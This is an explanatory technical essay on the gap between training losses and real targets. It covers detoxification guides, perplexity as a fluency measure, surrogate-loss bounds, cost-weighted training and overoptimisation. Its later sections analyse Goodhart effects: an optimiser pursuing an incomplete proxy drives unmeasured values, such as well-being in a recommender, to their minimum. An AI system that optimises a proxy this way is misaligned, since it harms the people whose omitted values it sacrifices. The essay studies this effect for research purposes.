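Liu and colleagues leave a theory of why their losses work to future research. Their intuition for the squared error is that it penalises both overestimates and underestimates of a text's probability, while likelihood doesn't penalise overestimates of observed texts. This explanation is incomplete because probabilities must add up to 1, so a model that overestimates one text has to underestimate others, which likelihood does penalise.

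The model-aligned losses may not be safe to minimise fully either. As SGD-RKL's fine-tuning continued, the average expected nontoxicity of its states fell from 0.067 after the first epoch to 0.058 after the fifth and 0.0013 after the hundredth, when practically every state predicted a toxic continuation. Liu and colleagues chose the model from the fifth epoch because these statistics looked reasonable, not because of its loss.

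### Does the result depend on how one measures fluency?

At 512 states, the likelihood-trained guides produced slightly less toxic text than the model-aligned ones (0.147 and 0.149, compared with 0.151 to 0.158). The likelihood-trained guides are therefore the better choice if only toxicity matters, and the verdict against them depends on including fluency in the target. Including it is reasonable, since few people want a system that avoids toxicity by giving empty replies, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the measure of fluency.

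The measure here is mean perplexity, which a few bad texts can dominate. If 99 texts out of 100 have a perplexity of 27 and the last one has 730,000, the mean is about 7,300. The two likelihood-trained guides had almost identical failure rates, so the huge difference between their mean perplexities at 512 states (7,355 against 55.7) may come from a handful of outputs. Medians would have shown whether it does, but the paper gives only means.

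Bad text can also score well on perplexity. The empty outputs with a perplexity below 2 count as extremely fluent by this measure. Weng and colleagues report perplexities of 12 to 14 for some rival systems, well below that of unsteered GPT-2. They treat these low values as a sign of unnatural repetition, because varied text is harder to predict. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) also found that repetition and sentence length can distort perplexity. In their tests, the share of distinct words in a text matched judgments of fluency more closely than perplexity did.

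The problem is worst when the systems being compared are very different. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2025) compares perplexity with SLOR, a measure that also corrects for how rare the individual words are. Close agreement between the two would give a correlation near −1, but for systems that control sentiment it was −0.07. Without two large chatbots that worked from prompts, it was −0.98. Liu and colleagues compare different guides for the same language model, which is closer to the comparison without the chatbots. The difference between perplexities of 27 and 200 is probably meaningful there, but not the difference between 26.8 and 27.3.

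The two papers also report different perplexities for the baseline, and the difference is unexplained. Both give a toxicity of 0.187 for the published TRACE guide at normal strength, but Weng and colleagues give a perplexity of 27.5 and Liu and colleagues give 36.7. At a stronger setting, Weng and colleagues report a toxicity of 0.163 and a perplexity of 29.8. On their figures, a likelihood-trained guide works well at moderate strength. The case against likelihood rests mainly on results at high strength.

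Both papers measure toxicity with Perspective, an automatic scoring service from Google, and Weng and colleagues also fitted their word weights to Perspective's scores. The guide may therefore lower Perspective's scores more than it lowers what readers would call toxicity.

Zhang and colleagues found a case where likelihood and quality did improve together. Their system forces given keywords into a sentence, again with an HMM as the guide. As the HMM trained, its log-likelihood on text from the language model rose, and so did the output's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written sentences. This doesn't contradict the later result, because Zhang and colleagues followed one guide as its loss fell, whereas Liu and colleagues compared guides trained on different losses. The keyword task also has a clear yes-or-no condition that an empty text fails.

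More training data had a mixed effect in TRACE. For the language model Gemma-2B, Weng and colleagues trained one HMM on 1 million texts and another on 10 million. The larger sample lowered toxicity from 0.195 to 0.189 but raised perplexity from 16.8 to 17.7.

The HMM may be a bigger limitation than its training loss. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, argue that standard guides of this kind often make too little use of the text so far. In their alternative, a neural network computes the probabilities of the hidden states from the language model's internal representation of the text, and a shared HMM then sums over continuations.

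### Stronger control usually costs fluency

Researchers knew before 2026 that strong guidance damages text. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested four guided systems without HMMs and found that perplexity rose rapidly in all four as control became stronger. In one example, they steered a text beginning "The potato" towards military topics. At a low strength, the system wrote about Europe's most popular vegetable. At three times that strength, it wrote that the potato was one of the world's first war weapons, and then "it was war war for war".

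They attribute this to the guide pushing at every word, even where the attribute does not fit naturally. The guide has no term for fluency, so as its weight grows it gradually outweighs the language model. They therefore added a regulator that weakens the push when the language model gives little probability to words with the attribute and strengthens it when such words fit. Across the four systems, this cut the rate at which perplexity rose with control to between 24% and 74% of its original value. The amount of fluency lost for a given amount of control therefore depends on the method.

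Activation steering changes a language model's internal signals while it writes, often by adding a fixed vector to them. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports a test of one such method on the language model Pythia-2.8B. When the steering factor doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, the score for the wanted concept rose from 0.50 to 0.82, while a combined score for fluency and instruction-following fell from 1.01 to 0.25. At a factor of 4, the combined score was 0.04 and the concept score was still rising. The model used as a judge scored related words as evidence of the concept even though the text was no longer coherent.

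Macocco and colleagues found a similar drawback in a wider comparison. They steered models towards 60 concepts and had a large language model judge the results. The steering methods that successfully added a concept made the text much less fluent, partly by making it repetitive. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding concepts but worse at removing toxicity.

Steering sometimes reduces fluency only slightly. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that steering a model towards several values at once lowered its judged fluency from 4.16 to about 4.0 on a five-point scale and raised mean perplexity by 0.2 to 0.3.

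*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) steers a language model using only a table of how often short word sequences occur in a sample of the desired style. The table is mixed into the model's predictions with a weight λ. For the style of *Don Quixote*, perplexity fell from 43.4 without mixing to 21.1 at λ = 0.1, then rose above 1,500 at λ = 0.8. The early fall may mean that the text improved or only that it became more predictable.

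### Going beyond a fine-tuned model

One can also steer by changing the parameters of the language model itself. Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 in opposite directions for each of five attributes, for example once on polite text and once on impolite text. If Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the resulting changes to the original parameters θ₀, then

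θ(t) = θ₀ + tΔ₊ + (1 − t)Δ₋

gives the impolite model at t = 0, the polite one at t = 1 and mixtures in between. Nothing stops t from going further. At t = 2, the formula adds the polite change twice and subtracts the impolite one.

Between 0 and 1, the attribute scores rose smoothly. For many attributes the trend continued down to about −1 and up to about 2. Further out, the scores became erratic and perplexity on Wikipedia text climbed steeply. So the model fine-tuned on polite text was not the politest model along its line, as the last section's argument would lead one to expect. The small-step argument doesn't determine where the improvement ends. Here it ended roughly one more step of the same length beyond the fine-tuned model.

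Steering text slightly beyond the training examples can improve control over its attributes with little change in perplexity. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) describes a system that represents each attribute as a bell-shaped cloud of points and generates text from points near its centre. When the researchers moved the centre slightly further from the opposite attribute, the average sentiment score rose from 97.1% to 99.7% and the topic score from 95.9% to 97.8%, while perplexity rose only from 54.3 to 54.6.

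### How reliable are the control scores?

Most of these attribute scores come from a single classifier, often a different one in each paper. Lorandi and Belz reran 12 control systems on the same prompts and averaged the scores from three classifiers. They could compare eight of the new scores, from six systems, with published ones. Five were lower and three were higher, and the correlation between the new and published scores was only 0.31, which was not statistically significant.

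The largest drop was for DExperts, a system that steers sentiment with two extra language models. Its score fell from the published 95.4% to 50.5% in the rerun. Guessing between positive and negative would give about 50%, so the control may not have worked at all this time, perhaps because the set-up differed. By contrast, the topic score of the system with the regulator, from Gu and colleagues, rose from 49.1% to 76.5%.

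Different classifiers can give the same texts different scores. For GeDi's sentiment control, one of the three classifiers gave 97.6% and another gave 81%, a larger difference than many of the improvements papers in this field report. TRACE was not among the 12 systems, so its results have not yet been tested in this way.

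## When does a lower loss guarantee a better result?

In the last section, the guide with the best log-likelihood produced text with by far the worst perplexity. Theorists have proved guarantees against this kind of reversal for a simpler task, classification, in which a model sorts inputs into categories. The goal is a low error rate, but training minimizes a surrogate loss such as NLL instead. If the loss gets close enough to its lowest possible value, the error rate must also be close to its lowest possible value.

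### From excess loss to excess error

Suppose the answer to a yes-or-no question has a 60% chance of being "yes", given the model's input. The best classifier answers "yes" and is wrong 40% of the time. A classifier that answers "no" is wrong 60% of the time, so its excess error, which is its error rate minus the lowest possible error rate, is 0.2. Similarly, excess loss is a classifier's loss minus the lowest possible loss.

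The lowest possible average NLL on this question is 0.673, which a model reaches by giving "yes" a probability of 0.6. A model that answers "no" gives "yes" a probability of at most 0.5. Among those predictions, 0.5 has the lowest loss, ln 2 = 0.693. A model that gets this question wrong therefore has an excess loss of at least 0.020.

The same argument works for any question. If the likelier answer has a probability of (1 + θ)/2, getting it wrong adds θ to the error rate and at least

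ψ(θ) = ½(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ) ln(1 − θ) = θ²/2 + θ⁴/12 + …

to the loss. All the terms in the series are positive, so ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2. Real data mix questions with different values of θ, but ψ curves upwards, so applying it to an average gives no more than averaging its values. Hence ψ(excess error) ≤ excess loss, and

excess error ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

An excess loss of 0.02 nats guarantees an excess error of at most 0.2. A model comes very close to both numbers if every question has a 60% chance of "yes" and the model always puts that chance at 49.99%, so the bound can't be much tighter.

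*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proves the general result. Each surrogate loss has its own function ψ, and no other function gives a tighter bound that holds for all classifiers and all data. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) shows that the square-root bound for cross-entropy also holds with more than two categories.

Because of the square root, halving the guaranteed error requires cutting the excess loss to a quarter. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) proves that this rate is exact for the smooth losses in common use. The hinge loss, which is made of straight lines, has a better, linear rate, with excess error never more than excess loss. But the best hinge prediction is the same whether the chance of "yes" is 51% or 99%, so the model's output doesn't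 give probabilities. The square-root theorem assumes that the loss is curved at the point where the classifier is undecided, and *Linear-Core Surrogates* (2026) presents smooth losses that achieve the linear rate.

The guarantee is also stronger when few questions have two almost equally likely answers. If the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.9, each question on which the model favors the other answer adds at least 0.368 nats to the excess loss and at least 0.8 to the excess error. The excess error is then at most 2.2 times the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 nats guarantees an excess error of at most 0.043, instead of 0.2. Bartlett and colleagues prove a more general version, and the stronger guarantee applies even if nobody knows how clear-cut the questions are.

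Some reasonable-looking losses have no guarantee. Let α be the model's score for the right answer, positive if the model chooses it. Bartlett and colleagues describe a loss that equals exp(−2α) for negative scores and exp(−α) for positive ones. It falls steadily as the score improves, but it has a kink at zero. If the chance that the right answer is "yes" is between one third and two thirds, the average loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero, so even perfect training leaves the classifier undecided. For convex losses, those that never curve downwards, a guarantee exists exactly when the loss has a well-defined, negative slope at zero.

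### Why the guarantee doesn't rank two models

All of these bounds concern how far a model's loss is from the best possible loss. They don't imply that, of two models, the one with the lower loss makes fewer mistakes.

Two models answer ten questions whose right answers are certain. Model A assigns a probability of 0.51 to every right answer. Model B assigns 0.99 to nine of the right answers and 0.4 to the tenth.

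| | Average NLL | Accuracy | Most mistakes its loss allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.673 | 100% | 9 |
| Model B | 0.101 | 90% | 1 |

Each mistake adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total loss. Model B's total loss of 1.01 therefore allows at most one mistake, and model A's total of 6.73 allows at most nine. Both models are within these limits, but B is less accurate even though its loss is less than a sixth of A's.

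Model A's loss is easy to reduce. Its log-odds for the right answer are ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04. If we multiply all its log-odds by 100, its probability for each right answer rises to 0.982 and its loss falls to 0.018, well below B's, but its answers stay the same. The same kind of rescaling can't correct B's mistake. Anyone who chooses between saved versions of a model by loss alone can therefore pick one that gives more wrong answers. A related problem arises when users sample a model many times.

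Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, set out a theory that explains the disagreement. Imagine a user who acts whenever the probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold t. Acting needlessly costs t, and failing to act when needed costs 1 − t. Every loss whose best forecast is the true probability is a weighted average of these costs over all thresholds. For NLL the weight is 1/[t(1 − t)], since a "yes" that received probability p incurs a cost at every threshold from p to 1:

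∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) / [t(1 − t)] dt = −ln p

The error rate depends only on the threshold 0.5. If all ten right answers are "yes", model A makes fewer errors at thresholds from 0.4 to 0.51, and model B makes fewer from 0.51 to 0.99. NLL takes all the thresholds into account, so B has the lower loss even though A is more accurate at 0.5.

If one model is at least as good as another at every threshold, it is no worse on any of these losses or on the error rate. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof that this happens when both models make ideal use of their information and one has all the other's information plus more. Claim (a) from the first section, that the model with the lower loss is better on the target, then holds for this pair. Real models rarely meet the condition. Model A doesn't, because it gives its predictions a probability of 51% and is right every time. Navas describes an unusual exception.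 For one geometric way of averaging probability vectors with three or more categories, all the suitable losses are essentially multiples of a single one, so they always rank forecasters in the same order.

### When the model is too simple

The theorem of Bartlett and colleagues compares a model with the best of all possible functions, but training searches only one class of models, such as all straight lines or all settings of one neural network. If that class is too small, its lowest-loss member may have nearly the worst error rate.

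Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, construct an example with one input x and a linear model, whose log-odds for "yes" are wx + b. Here is a version with specific numbers:

| x | Share of data | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | yes |
| −0.05 | 45% | no |
| 0.05 | 45% | yes |
| 1 | 5% | no |

With b = 0, any positive w makes the model right 90% of the time, but the NLL is lowest at w = −1.2, where the model is wrong 90% of the time. The loss there is 0.678, while every positive w gives a loss above 0.693. The few distant points affect the choice of w much more than the points near zero do. A large positive w makes the model confidently wrong about the distant points, while even at w = 1.2 the model gives the right answers near zero a probability of only 51.5%.

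Ben-David and colleagues show that this can happen with any convex loss, and that the error of the lowest-loss line can come arbitrarily close to 100% even though another line is almost always right. This is consistent with the earlier theorem because the line's excess loss is too high for a useful guarantee. A flexible enough model could reach a loss of zero on these data, so the excess is 0.678.

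The example depends on most of the data lying very close to the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues therefore also study the case where all inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the centre and some line classifies all but a share ν of them correctly with a margin of at least 1/B. The hinge loss then guarantees an error of at most (B + 1)ν, and no convex loss can guarantee less than half of that. If B is 4 and ν is 2%, the hinge loss guarantees an error of at most 10%, and no convex loss can guarantee less than 5%. For the exponential loss, the worst-case error grows exponentially with B.

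Label noise causes a similar problem. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) constructs two-dimensional data on which minimising any convex surrogate loss leaves an error rate roughly proportional to the noise rate divided by the margin, up to a maximum of one half. When the margin is small, the error rate is many times the noise rate.

Newer theorems, known as H-consistency bounds, measure a model's error and loss from the best in its own class, H. They have the form

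E − E* + M(error) ≤ Γ(L − L* + M(loss))

where E and L are the model's error rate and loss, and E* and L* are the lowest values in the class. Γ is the inverse of ψ, so for NLL it is at most the square root of twice its argument. The new term, M, is the minimisability gap. It is the lowest average loss (or error) that one model in the class can reach, minus the average if one could pick a different model for each input.

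In the four-group example, a separate line for each x could bring both the loss and the error arbitrarily close to zero. The gaps are therefore 0.678 for the loss and 0.10 for the error. For the line that minimises the loss, the bound allows an error rate of up to 99.6%, and the actual rate is 90%, so the bound is correct but practically useless here.

The bound is mainly useful for identifying what has to be small. If the class contains the best possible predictor, both gaps are zero and the earlier guarantee holds. Mao and colleagues consider the case of zero gaps particularly relevant to complex neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit most data. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) shows that, under general assumptions, any bound of this type for an arbitrary class must include the gaps.

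A low value of one loss can sometimes guarantee a good result on more than one target. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) proves that a classifier with nearly the lowest logistic loss also has nearly the lowest logistic loss for ranking positive examples above negative ones, if the gaps are small. Its results for the hinge loss are negative.

### When optimising one criterion optimises another

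In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) studies when "criterion collapse" occurs, meaning that the best model by one criterion must also be the best by another. A criterion is a way of summarising a model's losses on many cases, such as their mean, their maximum or the mean of the worst tenth.

Collapse is almost inevitable if the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, because the error rate then determines the whole distribution of losses. A model with a 5% error rate is wrong on half of its worst tenth of cases, and one with a 2% error rate is wrong on a fifth. Minimising the error rate therefore also minimises the error on the worst tenth. But minimising the error on the worst tenth may not minimise the error rate. If every available model is wrong at least 10% of the time, they all get their entire worst tenth wrong, so a model with 10% errors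 scores the same on this criterion as one with 30%.

With a surrogate loss, the result again depends on the model class. Holland proves that for a completely flexible binary classifier, optimising any of a broad family of criteria always gives the lowest error rate. One of these criteria is the "tilted" average, which gives extra weight to large losses. With such a classifier, emphasising the hardest cases this way won't produce a different trade-off between accuracy and another goal, such as fairness.

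Holland gives an example with three data points and a small class of two models, where the third point has a probability of, say, 10%.

| | Error rate | Mean NLL | Largest NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Second model | 90% | 1.92 | 2.13 |

The first model has a lower mean loss and higher accuracy. The second is wrong 90% of the time, but someone who wants to limit the worst loss would choose it.

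Holland also trained neural networks on four sets of images with five different criteria, choosing each criterion's settings for the best accuracy on held-out images. Test accuracy was practically the same across the criteria, but average test loss differed widely. Two of the criteria, which stop the training loss from falling too far, had much lower test losses than the others. One of them, Flooding, reverses the direction of training whenever the loss falls below a chosen threshold.

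### The case for training on the target

If a low loss guarantees so little, it seems natural to train on the target itself. Suppose a navigation program predicts the travel times of two routes that take 30 and 40 minutes. With one model, it predicts 36 and 35 minutes and chooses the slower route. With another, it predicts 10 and 60 minutes and chooses the faster one. The first model has a much lower mean squared error, 30.5 compared with 400, but its regret, the time lost compared with the best choice, is 10 minutes, while the second model's is zero. Decision-focused training adjusts a model to lower the regret, or a smooth approximation to it, instead of the prediction error.

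Statisticians use a related method, focused model selection, to choose a model for the particular quantity they want to estimate. Suppose a simple model estimates a drug's average effect with a bias of 1 and a variance of 1, while a complex one has no bias and a variance of 4. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, so it is 2 for the simple model and 4 for the complex one. If the simple model's bias is 3 for the effect on patients over eighty, and the variances are the same, its error rises to 10 and the complex model is better. A single choice based on overall likelihood would use the same model for both quantities. In targeted estimation, another related method, statisticians fit a general model and then adjust it in the direction that most affects the chosen quantity, to remove bias left by the general fit.

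Patel argues that a lower training loss does not guarantee a better result in computer vision. In image search, for example, a common target depends only on which images rank in the first few places. A tiny change in the similarity scores can change that list, while a much larger change can alter the usual training loss a lot without changing the list. Patel therefore built smooth versions of sorting and counting so that training could follow the target more closely, and reports state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks.

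In his work on edit distance, though, the learned approximation to the target was unreliable for some training examples, and filtering those out gave better results than the original method. Training "on the target" usually means training on another proxy, and a learned proxy, such as a reward model, can have errors that optimisation exploits.

The exact target is often impractical to train on. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finding the straight-line classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Bartlett and colleagues add a statistical reason to prefer a surrogate. With some very flexible classes of classifiers, minimising a suitable surrogate on a sample comes with guarantees for new data, while minimising the number of mistakes on the sample does not.

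### An experiment where building in the costs made things worse

A less drastic option is to keep a smooth loss but make it reflect the user's priorities. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than a false alarm, so developers often give pneumonia cases more weight in training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this helps.

In most of their experiments, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They then compared two procedures. In the first, they trained on the weighted loss, −w ln p, where p is the probability given to the right class and w is that class's weight. In the second, they trained on ordinary cross-entropy and adjusted the probabilities afterwards, multiplying each class's probability by its weight and rescaling so that they add up to 1. If there are only two classes and the unweighted model gives pneumonia a probability of 2%,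 the adjusted probability is

0.02 × 99 / (0.02 × 99 + 0.98) = 67%

so the system reports pneumonia. In effect, it does so whenever the original probability is above 1%.

The first application used 91,324 chest X-rays and a 121-layer neural network. The second used the standard image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a transformer already trained on other images. Autor and colleagues ran each procedure five times. Besides the weighted loss, they measured utility, a score that counts each correct answer by the weight of its class.

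| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
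| All X-ray classes, rarer ones more | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In all seven comparisons, models trained without the weights reached a lower weighted loss than models trained to minimize that loss, by between 1.4% and 27%. Except for infiltration, the worst run without weights beat the best run with them. The differences in utility were smaller, and in two cases there was none. The figures are averages of each run's best result on the test images, so they overstate how well both procedures perform.

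Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating the task of learning how likely each class is from the task of choosing an answer given those probabilities. The weights lead to the right choice, but they can reduce how much the loss improves when the model learns to tell images apart. Suppose half the images in a group show pneumonia, and the model could learn to split the group into two equal parts with rates of 30% and 70%. If the two class weights have the same sum in both losses, the split lowers the weighted loss by 0.0017 and the unweighted one by 0.041, about 25 times as much. The weighted model already gives every image in the group a 99% probability of pneumonia, so a finer distinction lowers its loss only slightly.

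This doesn't hold for every probability. Splitting images with a 1% chance of showing pneumonia into groups with 0.1% and 1.9% chances lowers the weighted loss about 15% more than the unweighted one. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might be best where early learning is very easy. Only 0.3% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, so much of the useful learning may well concern low probabilities, where the weights do less harm.

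A simpler possible explanation is that the 99-to-1 weights give roughly 190 pneumonia images about 23% of the total weight in training, so chance features of those few images can have a large influence. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because the unweighted model would then win even without adjustment, and it doesn't. But a model that hasn't been adjusted for the weights should do badly on a weighted loss under either explanation, so this test doesn't separate them. Neither explanation readily accounts for the size of the effect. The improvement was 1.4% for infiltration and 27% for cats, although each makes up about a tenth of its training images and received the same extra weight.

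Most earlier studies cited in the paper found little difference between including the costs during training and applying them afterwards. Autor and colleagues suspect that the harm grows with the complexity of the task, because previous work by three of them, which treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, found only a small effect.

Their result supports adjusting afterwards when a flexible model already gives good probabilities and we know how much each kind of error matters to the user. It doesn't extend to models that are too simple for the data. In the four-group example, the linear model with the lowest loss ranks the groups in the wrong order, and no threshold on its probabilities brings the error rate below 45%. Training a linear model to minimise the error rate directly would bring it down to 10%.

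## When does further optimisation push the target past its peak?

The guarantees in the previous section apply to models whose loss is already close to the lowest possible value. They don't cover what happens to the target on the way there. In the first section, two runs of gradient descent had identical loss curves, but because their steps went in different directions, the target improved to the end of one run, while in the other it improved for two steps and then got worse.

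### The condition for a step to help

Write L for the training loss and A for the target. A small step of gradient descent changes the parameters by −η∇L, where η is the step size and ∇L lists the slopes of the loss. To first order, the target changes by

change in A ≈ −η ∇A · ∇L

The dot means multiplying the matching slopes and adding up the results. The change is positive, so the target improves, as long as the step makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with ∇A, the direction in which the target rises fastest. The target peaks when the angle reaches 90 degrees and falls once the angle exceeds 90. The sign of the change doesn't depend on how high the loss is or how fast it falls.

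Some training methods already use this condition. *GRACE* (2026), which selects training data for reasoning models, derives the same formula and uses the angle to compare steps. *AlignedHPO* (2026) adjusts the settings of a loss so that its gradient points the same way as the gradient on validation data. Both need at least a rough estimate of the target's gradient, but *AlignedHPO* warns that gradients from small batches are very noisy, so the adjustments may follow the noise instead of a real difference between the two objectives.

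For a case simple enough to solve exactly, take one parameter θ that starts at 0, and a loss of ½(θ − 2)². If time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, small steps give

θ(t) = 2(1 − e⁻ᵗ)

Let the target be −(θ − c)², which peaks at θ = c with a value of 0. Its rate of change is 2(c − θ)(2 − θ), which is positive until θ reaches c. If c is between 0 and 2, θ reaches c at time ln[2/(2 − c)].

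| Best point for the target, c | Target at the start | Time of the peak | Target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −6.25 | never | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | −2.25 | 1.39 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.64 | 0.51 | −1.44 |
| −0.5 | −0.25 | at the start | −6.25 |

With a step size of 0.1, the peak for c = 1.5 comes after about 13 steps. The loss curve is identical in all four rows.

Full training goes past the peak in both middle rows, but it beats no training in only one of them. With c = 1.5, the target ends 0.25 points below its best value and 2 points above where it started. With c = 0.8, it ends 0.8 points below where it started. As with the five delays, going past the peak doesn't by itself make training a mistake. In this example, the target passes a peak whenever c is between 0 and 2, but it ends up worse than it started only if c is below 1, because the start is then closer to c than the loss minimum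 is.

The second half of the run with c = 1.5 counts as overoptimisation under the definition in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), even though the run as a whole was well worth doing. Someone needs to know where the peak is to decide when to stop, but has to compare the end of the run with the start to decide whether to train at all.

With more than one parameter, the target can peak during training even if it has no maximum. Take the loss from the second section, ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²), start both parameters at 1, and let the target be θ₁ − ½θ₂, which can grow without limit. The loss is much steeper in θ₂, so training brings θ₂ down first, and the target rises from 0.5 to 0.95 by time 0.04. After that, training mostly lowers θ₁, and the target falls towards 0. At the peak, the loss has fallen by 99%, and during the remaining 1% the target falls by about twice what it had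 gained.

### When the proxy leaves something out

These examples assume that the loss and the target disagree. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies one way they can disagree, in which the proxy omits something people value that competes for resources with the things the proxy includes.

In this model, the state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each. Each feature has a lowest possible value, and every increase in a feature uses up some of a limited resource. The proxy depends on only some of the features. A program improves the proxy step by step without exceeding the resource limit.

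Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the program could lower it a little and use the freed resource to increase a feature the proxy counts. The proxy would then rise, so the process had not converged.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the target is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

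Suppose, for example, that no value can go below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 2 each and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four values are 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.1 each and the others are at zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain the peak with a quantity they call sensitivity, the extra utility from putting a little more of the resource into a feature. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.25 and diversity only 0.07, so moving attention from diversity to revenue raises utility. The two sensitivities are equal when all the values are 5, and past that point the same move lowers utility. They prove that a proxy built from the most sensitive features is safe to improve a little, provided the optimiser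 wastes nothing. But raising those features makes them less sensitive, so the designer must keep changing the proxy.

### When does the omission do harm?

An omitted feature may reach its minimum without lowering utility much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition, which Neth calls Compactness in *Against Proxy Optimization*. It requires that, for every level of utility, the set of states within the resource limit that have at least that much utility is closed and bounded, ignoring the features' minimum values. Going far enough in any direction then either breaks the limit or takes utility below the chosen level. Their second theorem is that, under this condition, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, if some omitted feature can fall low enough.

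Neth has two objections. He illustrates them with a world that has only two valuable features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can go below 0, and the resource limit is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The target is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The target peaks at 6.64, when both features are 3.32. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so the target is only 4.25.

The target falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether optimising the proxy does harm. The theorem implies harm only if beauty can fall far enough, and here it can't because it can't go below zero.

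Neth also objects that Compactness excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose utility can't fall below 0. Then every state within the resource limit has a utility of at least 0, and with the minimum values ignored, those states extend downwards without limit. Squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function therefore breaks Compactness. But it doesn't change the ranking of states or the optimiser's path, so the move from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0) still leads to a worse state.

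He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state that is best for the target, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Given the first theorem, optimising the proxy fully will miss the best result if Minimal Balance holds, and will end below the starting point if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). Neth calls the shortfall from the best result ideal proxy loss, and the shortfall from the starting point actual proxy loss. The ideal loss is 2.40 from both starting points. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 (a gain) from (2, 2).

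Actual Balance is the condition that any state with the feature at its minimum is worse than the present. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, since the optimiser will certainly drive the feature to its minimum. The condition is still useful in practice because it depends only on the ranking of states, not on exact amounts of utility, so one can often judge directly whether it holds. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether it would be worse off than today if its papers had no significance at all, however many it published.

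Both conditions concern where the process ends, and Neth stresses that they don't predict how soon the target starts to fall. That depends on the path the optimiser takes. Suppose it raises happiness alone until it reaches the resource limit, and only then begins to sacrifice beauty. From (2, 2), the total climbs to 6 at (4, 2) and then drops to 4.25. From (3, 3), it climbs to 6.58 and then drops to the same 4.25. The total passes its peak in both cases, but only in the second does it end lower than it began.

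The target starts to fall exactly at the limit, (4, 2). Before that point, each step raises happiness (x) and leaves beauty (y) unchanged, so it makes an angle of 45 degrees with the direction in which the target rises fastest. From the limit on, each further unit of happiness lowers beauty by four units, and the angle jumps to 121 degrees.

### The same turn in sequential decisions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) found that boundaries also cause the target to rise and then fall in programs that make a series of decisions. It studied Markov decision processes, in which an agent's actions affect which state it enters next, and each action in each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

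One can summarise any policy by listing how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward. The possible lists form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, usually in far more than three dimensions. Training on a proxy reward moves the policy through this solid, roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

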